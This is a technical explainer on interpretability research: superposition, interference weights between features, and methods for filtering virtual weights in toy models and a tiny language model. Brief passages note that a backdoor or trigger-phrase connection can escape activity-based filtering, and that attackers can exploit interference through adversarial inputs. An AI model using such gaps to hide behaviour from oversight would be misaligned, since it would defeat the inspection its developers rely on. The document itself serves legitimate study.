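The GPT-2 results may not carry over to models with gated units. For large inputs, the output of an MLP layer in GPT-2 grows roughly in proportion to the input, while the output of a gated layer can grow with the square of the input. If an unusual token's vector is three times the normal length, a gated layer's output can be nine times the normal size. Without normalization, a second gated layer that receives this output could produce one 81 times the normal size. Replacing the normalization scale with a fixed constant is therefore riskier in these models.

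The closest test comes from Kanavalau and colleagues, who also trained small models on simple children's stories. These models had eight layers, SwiGLU units, RMSNorm and 1 million to 30 million parameters. Phasing out all normalization layers except the last during training raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. Phasing out the last one as well raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%, excluding one run that went wrong. So normalization can in principle be removed from models with gated units. But these models adapted to the change throughout most of their training, and simple stories contain few unusual inputs. Kanavalau and colleagues say that robustness to extreme values and the behaviour of models with billions of parameters remain open questions.

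Some newer models, such as OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, also normalize the queries and keys inside each attention head, which prevents attention scores from growing too large during training. This makes the scores practically independent of the residual stream's scale, but it also gives every head its own input-dependent divisors for queries and keys.

Normalizing queries and keys discards information about their lengths that models otherwise use. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, trained models with 190 million parameters and then swapped the lengths of the keys between texts, leaving their directions unchanged. The loss rose by 0.188 in a model with standard attention and by only 0.0001 in one that normalized queries and keys. At 7 billion parameters, the two designs reached almost the same loss on new text, 2.89 with standard attention and 2.90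 with the extra normalization. Models of that size can evidently train well without normalizing queries and keys, but the experiment did not remove the normalization of the residual stream.

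## How superposition creates unintended connections

Even if a researcher removed every normalization layer from a network and knew all of its features, including the exact directions the network uses to write and read each one, the virtual weights between those features would still include many connections that serve no purpose. This is because a network with more features than dimensions cannot make all of its feature directions orthogonal.

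### Why the unintended weights cannot all be zero

Let the residual stream have $d$ dimensions and carry $n$ features, with $n$ larger than $d$. Feature $i$ writes along the direction $w_i$, and the reader for feature $j$ reads along $r_j$. The virtual weight from feature $i$ to reader $j$ is the dot product $V_{ji} = r_j \cdot w_i$.

Suppose each reader should respond to its own feature with a weight of 1 and ignore all the others. The ideal table of virtual weights then has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. This table has rank $n$, meaning that none of its $n$ rows is a combination of the others. But the actual table is the product of an $n \times d$ matrix of readers and a $d \times n$ matrix of writers, so its rank is at most $d$, and it cannot equal the ideal table when $n > d$.

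A standard inequality gives the size of the gap. For any square matrix $M$,

$$|\text{trace}(M)| \le \sqrt{\text{rank}(M)}\;\lVert M\rVert_F ,$$

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and the Frobenius norm $\lVert M\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The trace of $V$ is $n$ and its rank is at most $d$, so its squared entries add up to at least $n^2/d$. The diagonal supplies $n$ of this total. The other $n(n-1)$ entries, which are the unintended weights, must supply at least $n^2/d - n = n(n-d)/d$. Dividing by their number and taking the square root gives

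$$\text{root-mean-square unintended weight} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}} .$$

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bound when each feature's reading and writing directions are identical.

For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the bound is about 0.06. Adding more features barely raises the bound, because it never exceeds $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.0625 here. But the number of unintended weights grows with the square of the number of features.

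The bound is on the average, so some unintended weights can be zero if others are larger. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if no unintended weight may exceed a tolerance $\epsilon$, the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to $\log n$. This is a mild requirement, and Shi and colleagues point to constructions that fit exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions into a space. A network that tolerates small unintended weights can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions.

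### Five features in two dimensions

A simple example has five features, A to E, in two dimensions. Their directions have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and each feature's reader uses the same direction as the feature. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart and have a dot product of −0.81.

Each feature thus has two unintended weights of 0.31 and two of −0.81. Their root mean square is $\sqrt{3/8} \approx 0.61$, which equals the bound, so no other arrangement of five features in a plane has a lower one.

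Shrinking every reader to 0.4 of its length makes it respond more weakly and lowers the total squared difference from the ideal table from 7.5 to 3, which Shi and colleagues show is the minimum. But this shrinks the intended and unintended weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Training can produce this arrangement. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found the two pentagon angles in small networks trained until their loss settled, with each feature active a quarter of the time.

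### How a network tolerates the overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued that superposition works when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, and when a nonlinear function filters out the interference. The pentagon shows how. Give each reader a ReLU and a bias of −0.31, and let every active feature have a strength of 1:

| Active features | Output A | Output B | Output C | Output D | Output E |
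|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the ReLU removes the two negative readings and the bias removes the two readings of 0.31, but the bias also reduces A's own output to 0.69. The network also gives the right output when the neighbours A and B are both active. When A and C are active, however, they nearly cancel each other and together push B, which lies between them, above its threshold. The network then reports B, which is absent, instead of A and C.

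Such errors matter little if they are rare. If each feature is active on 2% of inputs, independently of the others, then A and C are both active on one input in 2,500.

The same reasoning applies to 4,096 features in 256 dimensions. If 10 features are active at a strength of 1 and the signs of their unintended contributions are effectively random, those contributions add up to about 0.06 × √10 ≈ 0.19 in the reading of a typical feature. A threshold of 0.5 would block more than 99% of these stray readings. If all the other features were active, the total would be about 3.9, nearly four times the intended signal.

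### Weight superposition

So far, each feature has only needed to connect to its own readout. In a real network, a layer computes new features from old ones, and the connections between them overlap just as the features do. Chris Olah called this weight superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*.

Suppose that an earlier layer's features have directions $u_i$, a later layer's features have directions $v_j$, and the intended weight from $i$ to $j$ is $W^*_{ji}$. The natural way to build all the intended connections into one matrix is to add them up:

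$$W = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ji}\, v_j\, u_i^{\top} .$$

A researcher who knows all the directions can then calculate the virtual weight from feature $k$ to feature $l$:

$$v_l^{\top} W u_k = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ji}\,(v_l\cdot v_j)(u_i\cdot u_k) .$$

Every intended connection contributes to every virtual weight, in proportion to the product of the overlaps at its two ends. Suppose both layers use the pentagon and the only intended connection is from A to A, with a weight of 1. The table then contains 24 unintended weights. The connection from A to C has a weight of −0.81, and the one from C to C has a weight of (−0.81) × (−0.81), or about 0.65, even though neither of its ends is A.

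Olah noted that overlapping weights can also reinforce one another. If we add connections from B to B, C to C and so on, each with a weight of 1, their side effects raise the A-to-A weight to 2.5.

The simple sum of the intended connections therefore overestimates the actual weight, and Olah and colleagues later concluded that it may often be the wrong model. In their example, a network must multiply each of two features by 2 using only one dimension. It can store one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number, so a single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding the two intended connections would give 4. In such cases, the shared weight is closer to the maximum of the intended weights than to their sum.

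Compressed sensing, a set of techniques for recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements, would be a natural tool for undoing the overlap, but it requires the values to combine linearly. Methods that split a network's weights into a sum of separate mechanisms make a similar assumption.

### Interference weights in toy models

Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in toy models because the intended connections there are known. They call their note preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in its claims.

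Their simpler model squeezes 100 features through 20 dimensions and tries to reproduce them:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b) .$$

Each feature is active 2% of the time. The intended connections run from each feature to itself, so the diagonal of $U = W^{\top}W$ contains the real weights and almost all the other entries are interference. If the model gave all 100 features a weight of 1, the bound on the average unintended weight would be 0.20.

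Olah and colleagues stopped training the toy model early because this gave a closer match to *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model. *Towards Monosemanticity* calculated the virtual weights from features to output tokens. For a feature active on Hebrew text, the histogram of these weights had a large cluster around zero and a tail of weights to tokens that fitted the feature. The toy model's histogram had a similar shape. In the toy model, Olah and colleagues could confirm that the tail consisted of useful weights by removing each weight and measuring the change in loss.

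They then trained a second copy from a different random starting point. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. When both copies trained for longer, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not. The 2023 study had found a similar pattern between two language models. Comparing two training runs might therefore help identify interference, though it requires matching the features of one model with those of the other.

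Interference weights can be as large as real ones, so a researcher cannot filter them all out by ignoring weights below some size. The 2023 study found interference weights this large in a feature for base64, a code that represents data as strings of letters and digits.

To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues built a model with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its target is

$$y = \text{ReLU}(A x + v),$$

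where $A$ is a random table of intended connections and $v$ sets every bias to −0.1. The table divides the features into eight groups. Connections exist only within a group, about one in ten possible connections is present, and their strengths are random numbers between 0 and 1. That makes roughly 200 intended connections among 16,384 virtual weights. The model has separate matrices for compressing and expanding:

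$$y' = \text{ReLU}(W_{up} W_{down}\, x + b) .$$

In this model, real and interference weights overlapped heavily in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The effect depends on the setup. Olah and colleagues struggled to find a suitable table $A$, and the one they chose lost some of the properties they wanted when training continued until the loss settled.

### Two definitions of an interference weight

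One definition of interference is the difference between an observed virtual weight and the ideal weight, which is the one the model would have if its features did not have to share dimensions. Under the other definition, a virtual weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

The definitions can conflict. Suppose the ideal weight is 0.8 and the observed weight is 0.5. This weight contains interference of −0.3 under the first definition, but it is a real weight under the second because removing it makes the model worse.

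The two definitions can also give different answers when features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The ideal weight between the two would be zero if the network had enough dimensions to represent every word without overlap, so the observed weight is interference under the first definition. It is not interference under the second, because it improves the reconstruction.

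Prieto and colleagues found more of this helpful overlap in networks with few dimensions and in networks trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. A network needs smaller weights to exploit correlations than to store each feature separately and filter out the interference. Language models are usually trained with weight decay on text full of correlated features, so an overlap between related features may well be useful. For weights between unrelated features, the standard account, that interference is noise, remains more plausible.

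*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the second definition to a trained language model. Both definitions require too much computation for large models. The first requires training a table with one entry for each ordered pair of features, and the second requires testing every entry separately. For 10 million features, the table would have 100 trillion entries.

### Using activity to filter the weights

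Checking which connections a model uses on real text takes less computation. If two features are never active together on that text, a positive virtual weight between them has no effect there, however large it is.

Let $a_i$ be the activation of the source feature, $a_j$ the activation of the target feature, and $V_{ij}$ the virtual weight from source to target. *Circuit Tracing* uses a measure called expected residual attribution (ERA), which averages the source's direct contribution over all tokens, counting only those where the target is active:

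$$\text{ERA}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij} .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over tokens, and $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations often have no clear meaning, so *Circuit Tracing* also introduces a target-weighted version (TWERA), which gives more importance to tokens where the target is strongly active:

$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\,a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij} .$$

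Suppose a source feature is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, each time with an activation of 3, and has virtual weights to three targets:

| Activity of the target | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the source | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active at 4 on the same 10 tokens and nowhere else | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| Active at 0.1 on 500 tokens, including those 10 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.03 |

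Ranking connections by virtual weight puts the unused one first. Expected residual attribution (ERA) removes it but favours the target that is weakly active on half of all tokens. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) favours the target that responds strongly to the same tokens as the source.

Both measures handle inhibition badly. If a source has a strongly negative weight to a target and always keeps it off, the two are never active together, so the connection scores zero even though it controls the target. TWERA can also give a high score to a connection with a tiny virtual weight just because its features are often active together. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that TWERA reorders connections much more than removing large interference weights would.

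Both measures are averages over a sample of text, so they support claims only about average behavior. A connection that implements a backdoor can score zero, just as one caused by interference can.

### Virtual weights in larger models

*Circuit Tracing* applied these ideas to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Its features come from cross-layer transcoders, so one feature can write to several layers. The virtual weight between two features is therefore the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for all the layers the source writes to before the target reads.

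In the 18-layer model, one feature promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Ranking the connections by TWERA removed many of these unrelated features and kept the most sensible features, such as one for ultimate frisbee and another that promotes game names.

The researchers also sampled 1,000 features of this model and checked which pairs were ever active together across about 150 million tokens. Most virtual weights were small, and most of the smallest ones connected features that were never active together. The same was true of a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, since a connection that was unused in the sample might matter on a rare token outside it.

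In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the virtual weights became readable once the researchers restricted the set of features. They ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least 10 of these prompts. Most of the remaining connections near the features for 36 + 59 then made sense. Features for the two numbers connect to features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. These connect to features for the sum, such as one for sums ending in 5. Other features track the approximate size of the numbers and their sum.

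The restriction did not change the virtual weights, so the full table already contained the intended connections, but the others made them hard to find. Choosing the features still required running the model. The result also covers only direct connections through the residual stream, not those that pass through attention heads.

### Testing the filters on a known answer

Olah and colleagues tested four methods that need little computation for finding real weights in their toy model, where a weight counted as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The methods ranked connections by the size of the virtual weight, by ERA, by TWERA, and by how often source and target are active together. The rankings looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total effect on the loss they captured than by how many real weights they found, so they can miss many real weights and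 still find those that matter most.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, did much better by learning the ranking. Their method gives every virtual weight an adjustable score. At each training step it draws a random number $k$, approximately keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. This produces a single ranking that should work for any number of weights a researcher keeps.

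They rebuilt the model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, but fixed the compressing matrix at random values instead of training it. This reproduced the overlap between real and interference weights more reliably. Their method clearly outperformed all four rankings that take little compute, as did Expected Gradients, an existing technique based on the slopes of the loss.

Arora and colleagues also changed the test, because the effect of removing one weight can be misleading when weights interact. Suppose two sources are always active together and contribute +0.5 and −0.5 to the same target. Removing either weight alone changes the output, so both may look important, but removing both changes nothing. Arora and colleagues therefore removed all weights below a given rank at once. With their ranking, the loss at some cutoffs was lower than that of the complete model, because the removed weights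 had been making the model perform worse.

This improvement does not carry over directly to the original network. The pruned table can have a rank above 16, in which case no network with a 16-dimensional bottleneck can implement it. The method also needs one score for every pair of features, which is easy for 16,384 pairs but not for 100 trillion.

### Whether researchers may ignore interference weights

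Olah and colleagues think that research on alignment, which asks whether an AI system's goals and behaviour are what its developers intended, can probably ignore interference weights. They regard these weights as essentially noise, because the weights do not help the model predict text and would mostly disappear if the model could train with a separate dimension for each feature. A plan or goal that training has built into a network should therefore be found among the real weights. The researchers say this argument needs serious scrutiny and that they are not fully convinced by it. Whether it is correct may determine whether anyone can read a whole network from its weights, because separating out the real weights is useful only if the rest can be ignored.

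The argument applies only to what training built into the network, which is not everything the network can do. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that interference weights are a real part of the model's computation. They contribute to the output whenever their source features are active. A claim that is meant to hold for every input must therefore include them, or at least bound their combined effect.

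Interference may also be strongest between features that rarely occur together, where ordinary text is least likely to reveal it. Olah and colleagues trained another toy model on two sets of 100 features that never occur together. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. These weights don't increase the training loss, because no training example activates features from both sets.

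*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that interference stays manageable on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces. In the pentagon, activating A and C turns on B even though B isn't present. This could help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes, often invisible to a person, that make a network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and on ResNet18, an image classifier, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

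The bound shows why small changes could be enough. With 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the squared unintended weights into a reader add up to at least 15 on average. For a reader at that average, an attacker who could freely adjust the other 4,095 features could shift the reading by 1 by changing each feature only about 0.004 in the right direction. The reader's own feature contributes the same amount at a strength of 1. Real attackers control pixels or tokens instead of individual features, so they may not be able to make these changes.

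## Interference weights measured in a small language model

Researchers know which connections a toy model should learn, but not which ones a model trained on real text should learn. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* therefore evaluates each virtual weight by whether removing it worsens the model's predictions.

### A model with few other obstacles

Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, an MLP layer with 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the MLP layer.

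This design removes the other obstacles as far as possible. The model has no normalization layers, so no connection depends on a normalization scale. It has only one layer, so there are few routes from input to output, and each is a fixed product of matrices. The transcoder replaces the neurons with features that are easier to interpret, although the input still determines which features are active and where the heads attend. The model's inputs and outputs are tokens, which need no interpretation, so if a direct connection from one token to another makes no sense, poorly chosen features can't be the reason.

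Multiplying out the matrices gives six families of virtual weights. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions that a token can have in the text:

| From | To | Route | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Output score | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Token or position | Output score | Through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Token or position | Transcoder feature | Direct | 21.0 million |
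| Token or position | Transcoder feature | Through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Transcoder feature | Output score | Direct | 16.8 million |
| Token or position | Token or position | Attention score in one of four heads | 104.9 million |

Together they make about 331 million weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. With these weights and a correction at each token for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model reproduces the original's output exactly. The correction doesn't belong to any virtual weight, so the measurements leave it out.

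### The token "IN"

One text in the training data contains the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". Given the text up to "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but none of the three main routes to the output ranks "E" first. The direct route scores " Mrs" highest, the attention heads score "ely" highest, and the MLP layer scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because all three routes score it fairly high.

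The direct route combines the effects of the current token and its position. Apart from the effect of position, the token "IN" has its largest direct weight to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight raises the probability of "utions", it lowers the probability of tokens that could be correct.

If training could adjust each virtual weight separately, there would be no reason for this one to be large. But the weight is the dot product of the embedding of "IN" and the unembedding of "utions". Changing either vector also changes thousands of other virtual weights, some of which the model needs.

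### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson measure two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Let $a$ be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the scores of all possible next tokens, and let $p$ be the model's probabilities for those tokens. Then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

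where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the tokens of a text sample. The variance measures how unequal the amounts in $a$ are, counting each possible next token in proportion to its probability. If a weight adds the same amount to every score, the variance is zero, and the softmax output doesn't change either. The formula estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. Its unit is the nat, the same unit as the model's loss.

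For a weight $w$ that leads to the score of a single token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the source. For a direct weight from a token, $s$ is 1 when that token is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose a weight of 2 leads to a token with a probability of 0.01%, and a weight of 0.5 leads to a token with a probability of 30%. When their source is present, the first has an effect of about 0.0002 nats and the second about 0.026. The second weight has more than 100 times the effect even though it is a quarter of the size. The large weight to "utions" can therefore have little effect, because the other routes keep that token's probability very low.

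Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight. For a weight that leads to a single score, the change in loss at one token is

$$\log\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}(j\text{ comes next}),$$

where the last factor is 1 if token $j$ is the actual next token and 0 if it is not. Take the weight of 0.5 again, and suppose its target really does come next 30% of the time. Removing the weight then raises the loss by 0.024 nats on average, so the weight is helpful. If the target comes next only 20% of the time, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.026, so the weight is harmful. Its effectiveness is the same in both cases, because effectiveness depends only on what the model predicts and not on which token follows. For "utions" after "IN", the second term is always zero and the first is always negative, so the weight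 does harm wherever it has any effect.

For weights that lead to features, the effectiveness calculation tests whether removing the weight would switch the feature on or off. It can therefore detect a weight that keeps a feature inactive, which expected residual attribution (ERA) and its target-weighted version (TWERA) miss. Otherwise the three measures are similar, and Turner, Wu and Batson advise readers not to make much of the change of measure.

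These measurements take a lot of text, even for such a small model. The researchers measured the effectiveness of every weight in a single pass over 537 million tokens, more than five times as many as the model trained on. Helpfulness is easy to calculate for weights that lead to output scores, but for the others it requires running the model without the weight. Most weights also help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a great many tokens to tell whether a weight helps or hurts on average. The researchers therefore estimated helpfulness for the whole model from random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

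### Large weights and important weights

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked the direct weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the top-ranked tokens were plausible upper-case continuations. The median direct weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest one, but 10,000 times less effective than the most effective one.

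A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to its usefulness. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and ranking by effectiveness instead of size gives almost the same list. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves these tokens down, but some of the weights that remain near the top are harmful.

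To find out how common these cases are, Turner, Wu and Batson estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights were barely helpful or harmful. The middle of the range contained both helpful and harmful weights, and the top contained only helpful ones. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. We would expect this pattern because training corrects weights that do serious damage but puts little pressure on weights whose effects barely reach the output. Ranking the weights by size instead gave a smaller gap, and only in some families.

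### Two routes that cancel

Reading the weights can lead to a wrong conclusion even when each number is correct, as one transcoder feature shows. This feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, and its 50 strongest activations all occur in blocks of repeated declarations in program code.

The feature's largest positive direct weights instead come from positions, as if the feature detected how far into the text a token is. The weight from the newline token is positive but small. The strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, although the feature is sometimes weakly active on some of them.

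Positions also affect the feature through the attention heads. In 271 texts, this contribution almost cancelled the direct one, falling by about 0.99 when the direct contribution rose by 1. Their sum was roughly constant and never supplied more than about 30% of the input that the feature needs to become active. A researcher who read only the direct weights would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about which positions increase the feature's input from one who read only the weights through the heads. Adding the two tables of weights would not give the total effect for every text, because how much each earlier position contributes depends on the attention patterns.

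The attention heads carry the important input from earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but the other whitespace tokens need more of it to activate the feature because their direct weights are negative. Suppose the feature becomes active at 3 and the heads contribute 4. A newline with a direct weight of 0.1 reaches 4.1 and activates the feature, but a space with a direct weight of −2 reaches only 2 and does not.

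Ranking the direct weights by effectiveness or helpfulness supports this explanation, because the negative whitespace weights and the newline weight rank highest. The position weights rank lower, partly because each position occurs only once in 1,024 tokens, which keeps the average effect of its weight small.

### How many weights remain

If most of the 331 million weights were interference, a researcher could delete them and read the rest. Turner, Wu and Batson removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text not used in training. The complete model's loss on this text is 3.38 nats.

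| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The loss rose far more at every stage when the researchers removed the smallest weights first. Even with 85% of its weights removed, the expanded model still has about 17 times as many weights as the original has parameters. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, close to the original's parameter count, the model performed much worse.

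To find out whether a better ranking would let them remove many more weights, they estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. On average, 47.6% were helpful, about 13% had no effect, and the rest were harmful. If the same percentage holds across the whole model, nearly 158 million weights are helpful. Even counting only weights whose confidence interval excludes zero, tens of percent are helpful.

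Most of these weights, however, help very little. In the sample, 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. In the whole model, those shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. The total harm is about one thirteenth of the total help.

Nobody has built a model with only the 8 million weights, though that figure is the most encouraging one for a researcher who wants to read the model. Finding those weights would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million. The percentages also come from removing one weight at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. For example, the newline feature's position weights act through two routes whose contributions cancel. If we removed the weights of only one route, the other route's contribution would no longer be cancelled.

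Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that no method of scoring weights will do much better than effectiveness. The learned ranking that Arora and colleagues tested on a toy model selects weights by their joint effect, which is a reason to keep the question open. Applying it to the tiny language model would require 331 million scores, about as many as a small language model has parameters, so the experiment looks feasible.

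### Filtering depends on the data

Like ERA and TWERA, effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over text. If a feature is active only after a trigger phrase that is absent from that text, a researcher who filters by effectiveness removes its weights first, however large they are. The filtered model's low loss on held-out text does not rule this out, because that text comes from the same collection as the training text. The filtered weights therefore support claims about average behavior on a distribution of text, not claims that hold for every input.

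The original network also keeps all of its connections, so it still raises the score of "utions" after "IN".

We could try to extend the description to every input by bounding the combined effect of the removed weights. This is simple for the direct weights to the output scores. Only one token and one position are present at a time, so the error in any score is at most the size of the largest removed token weight plus the size of the largest removed position weight. But this bound is loose because filtering by effectiveness removes some very large weights, including the one from "IN" to "utions". Removing the smallest weights first would give the tightest bound for a given number of removed weights, but it harms predictions on real text much more than filtering by effectiveness does.

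### Whether a different basis would be sparser

Filtering by effectiveness left too many weights to read. Turner, Wu and Batson think this is mainly because of the basis, the set of units between which they calculated the weights. The number of weights a computation needs can depend heavily on the basis. Suppose each of 100 adjectives raises the score of each of 200 nouns by the same amount. Between tokens, this rule takes 20,000 weights, all of them helpful. With one unit for the adjectives and another for the nouns, it takes 301 weights: 100 into the first unit, one between the units and 200 out of the second.

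They suggest that units for languages or parts of speech might help. They also note that several transcoder features respond to unrelated things and that the four attention heads probably do too. A better transcoder alone would not be enough, because about 63% of the virtual weights do not involve transcoder features. These weights connect tokens and positions with output scores or with one another.

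We could test this explanation by rewriting the same trained model in a new basis and repeating the measurements. At present, keeping the increase in loss to about 0.01 nats takes 99 million weights. If a new basis needed only a few million, the explanation would be right. The count would have to include the weights that define the new units, such as the 300 in the example, because otherwise a researcher could make the table look sparse by moving the complexity into the definitions of the units. If several well-designed bases still needed tens of millions of weights, it would become more likely that the computation itself is dense.

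A second test would use a network whose true units and connections are known. Shi and colleagues note that parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into learned components, does not yet have such a test with known interference.

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes an earlier attempt to find a sparser basis in the six-layer model Pythia-70M. The method trains features together with a mask that keeps or deletes each virtual weight between them, so training can favour features that need few connections. Many of the resulting features and connections made sense, but one feature for capitalised words after "of" kept 169 connections. Most of these came from features for "of" in different contexts, although a single feature for "of" would have been enough. Many other features stopped activating during training, so the result is weak evidence about whether a sparse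 basis exists.

### Neurons as the basis

Several researchers have argued for using a network's own neurons as the basis for interpreting it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

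In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each time the model ran. The loss rose by only 2.9%. This shows that few neurons matter on any one input, but those neurons can differ between inputs, so the number of weights that matter across all text could still be very large.

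Interference would also remain if neurons were good units of analysis. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much noise. If this is right, neurons are good units, but the virtual weights between them still contain interference because they pass through a residual stream with overlapping features. In the tiny model, 1,024 neurons share 256 dimensions. Using these neurons in place of the 4,096 transcoder features would remove the transcoder's errors, but would only reduce the number of virtual weights from 331 million to 240 million. Measuring the effectiveness and helpfulness of those 240 million weights would be a direct way to compare the two bases.

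## How the number of paths grows with depth

The tiny language model in the previous section has one layer, so a token can affect its output along only ten paths. A path is a route from input to output that passes through a particular sequence of components and skips the rest. Each additional layer multiplies the number of paths, so a deep network would have too many to read through even if every virtual weight were readable.

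### Counting the paths

In each layer of a transformer, a path can go through one of the $H$ attention heads or skip them all. It can then go through the MLP layer or skip it. A layer therefore offers $(1+H)\times 2$ choices, and a model with $L$ layers has

$$\big(2(1+H)\big)^L$$

paths. For one layer with four heads this is 10. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives $26^{12}$, or about $9.5\times10^{16}$. A program that examined a million paths per second would need about 3,000 years to get through them. With 80 layers of 64 heads, the size of Llama 3.1 70B, the number is about $10^{169}$.

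These figures treat each MLP layer as a single component. If each of the 3,072 neurons in a layer is counted separately, GPT-2 small has about $10^{55}$ paths. The figures also ignore token positions, although a head can bring information from any earlier position in the text.

### Adding up paths without listing them

A huge number of paths does not always make a network hard to compute by algebra. Suppose every layer only multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $A_l$ and adds the result back. Layer $l$ then turns $x$ into $(I + A_l)\,x$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Two such layers give

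$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1 .$$

The four terms are the four paths: skip both layers, use only the first, use only the second, or use both. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general case, in which a linear network with $L$ layers is a sum of $2^L$ paths. Twelve layers give 4,096 paths, but computing their sum takes only eleven matrix multiplications. Including the embedding and unembedding gives a single table from tokens to scores, like that of the model with no layers.

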